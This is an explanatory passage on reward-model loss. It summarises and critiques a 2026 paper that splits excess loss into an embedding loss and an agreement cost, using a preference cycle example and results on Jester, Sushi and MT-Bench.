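More features allow a reward model to fit more noise, but they can also expose disagreements that no reward model can fit. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate the two parts of a reward model's excess loss, which is how far its loss is above the lowest possible for any predictor:

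excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The embedding loss arises when different responses have the same features. The agreement cost arises when no single set of rewards fits the pooled preferences as represented by the features.

In the cycle from the first section, two thirds of people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the features do not distinguish A from C, people's preferences between this group and B average out to 50%. Equal rewards fit that perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero, and the embedding loss is 0.057 per comparison. If the features distinguish all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, but no rewards can fit the cycle. The best rewards are still equal, and the agreement cost is 0.057.

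Dong and colleagues measured the embedding loss and the agreement cost on Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (judgements of chatbot responses). They represented each item with a pretrained text model and varied the number of dimensions. As the dimension increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Dong and colleagues use these opposite trends to explain why the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

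This explanation is incomplete. A reward model can ignore additional features, so they cannot raise the lowest loss it can reach on the full data. In the example with A, B and C, the total is the same with either set of features. An increase at high dimensions must therefore depend on how the rewards were limited or fitted. Dong and colleagues' theorem restricts the reward differences to a range that changes with the features. In their experiments, they fitted explicit rewards by gradient descent, which may stop short of the best fit. For DPO, they averaged the rewards of a fixed model within groups of similar responses. Their results are convincing evidence that finer features reveal more conflict, but weaker evidence that a developer should choose fewer features.

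Neither part of the loss is overfitting in the usual sense. Dong and colleagues fitted and evaluated the rewards on the full datasets, so there was no generalisation gap to measure. Collecting more labels would reduce overfitting, but the loss from a cycle would remain even with unlimited data. Parametric complexity does not reliably predict the agreement cost, although it also rises with the number of features. If all annotators had the same Bradley–Terry preferences and the features distinguished every response, the agreement cost would be zero, but the complexity would be just as high.

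A developer can distinguish overfitting from a preference cycle by comparing the training and held-out losses. When a reward model overfits, its training loss falls while its held-out loss rises. A preference cycle among responses that recur in the data keeps both losses high.
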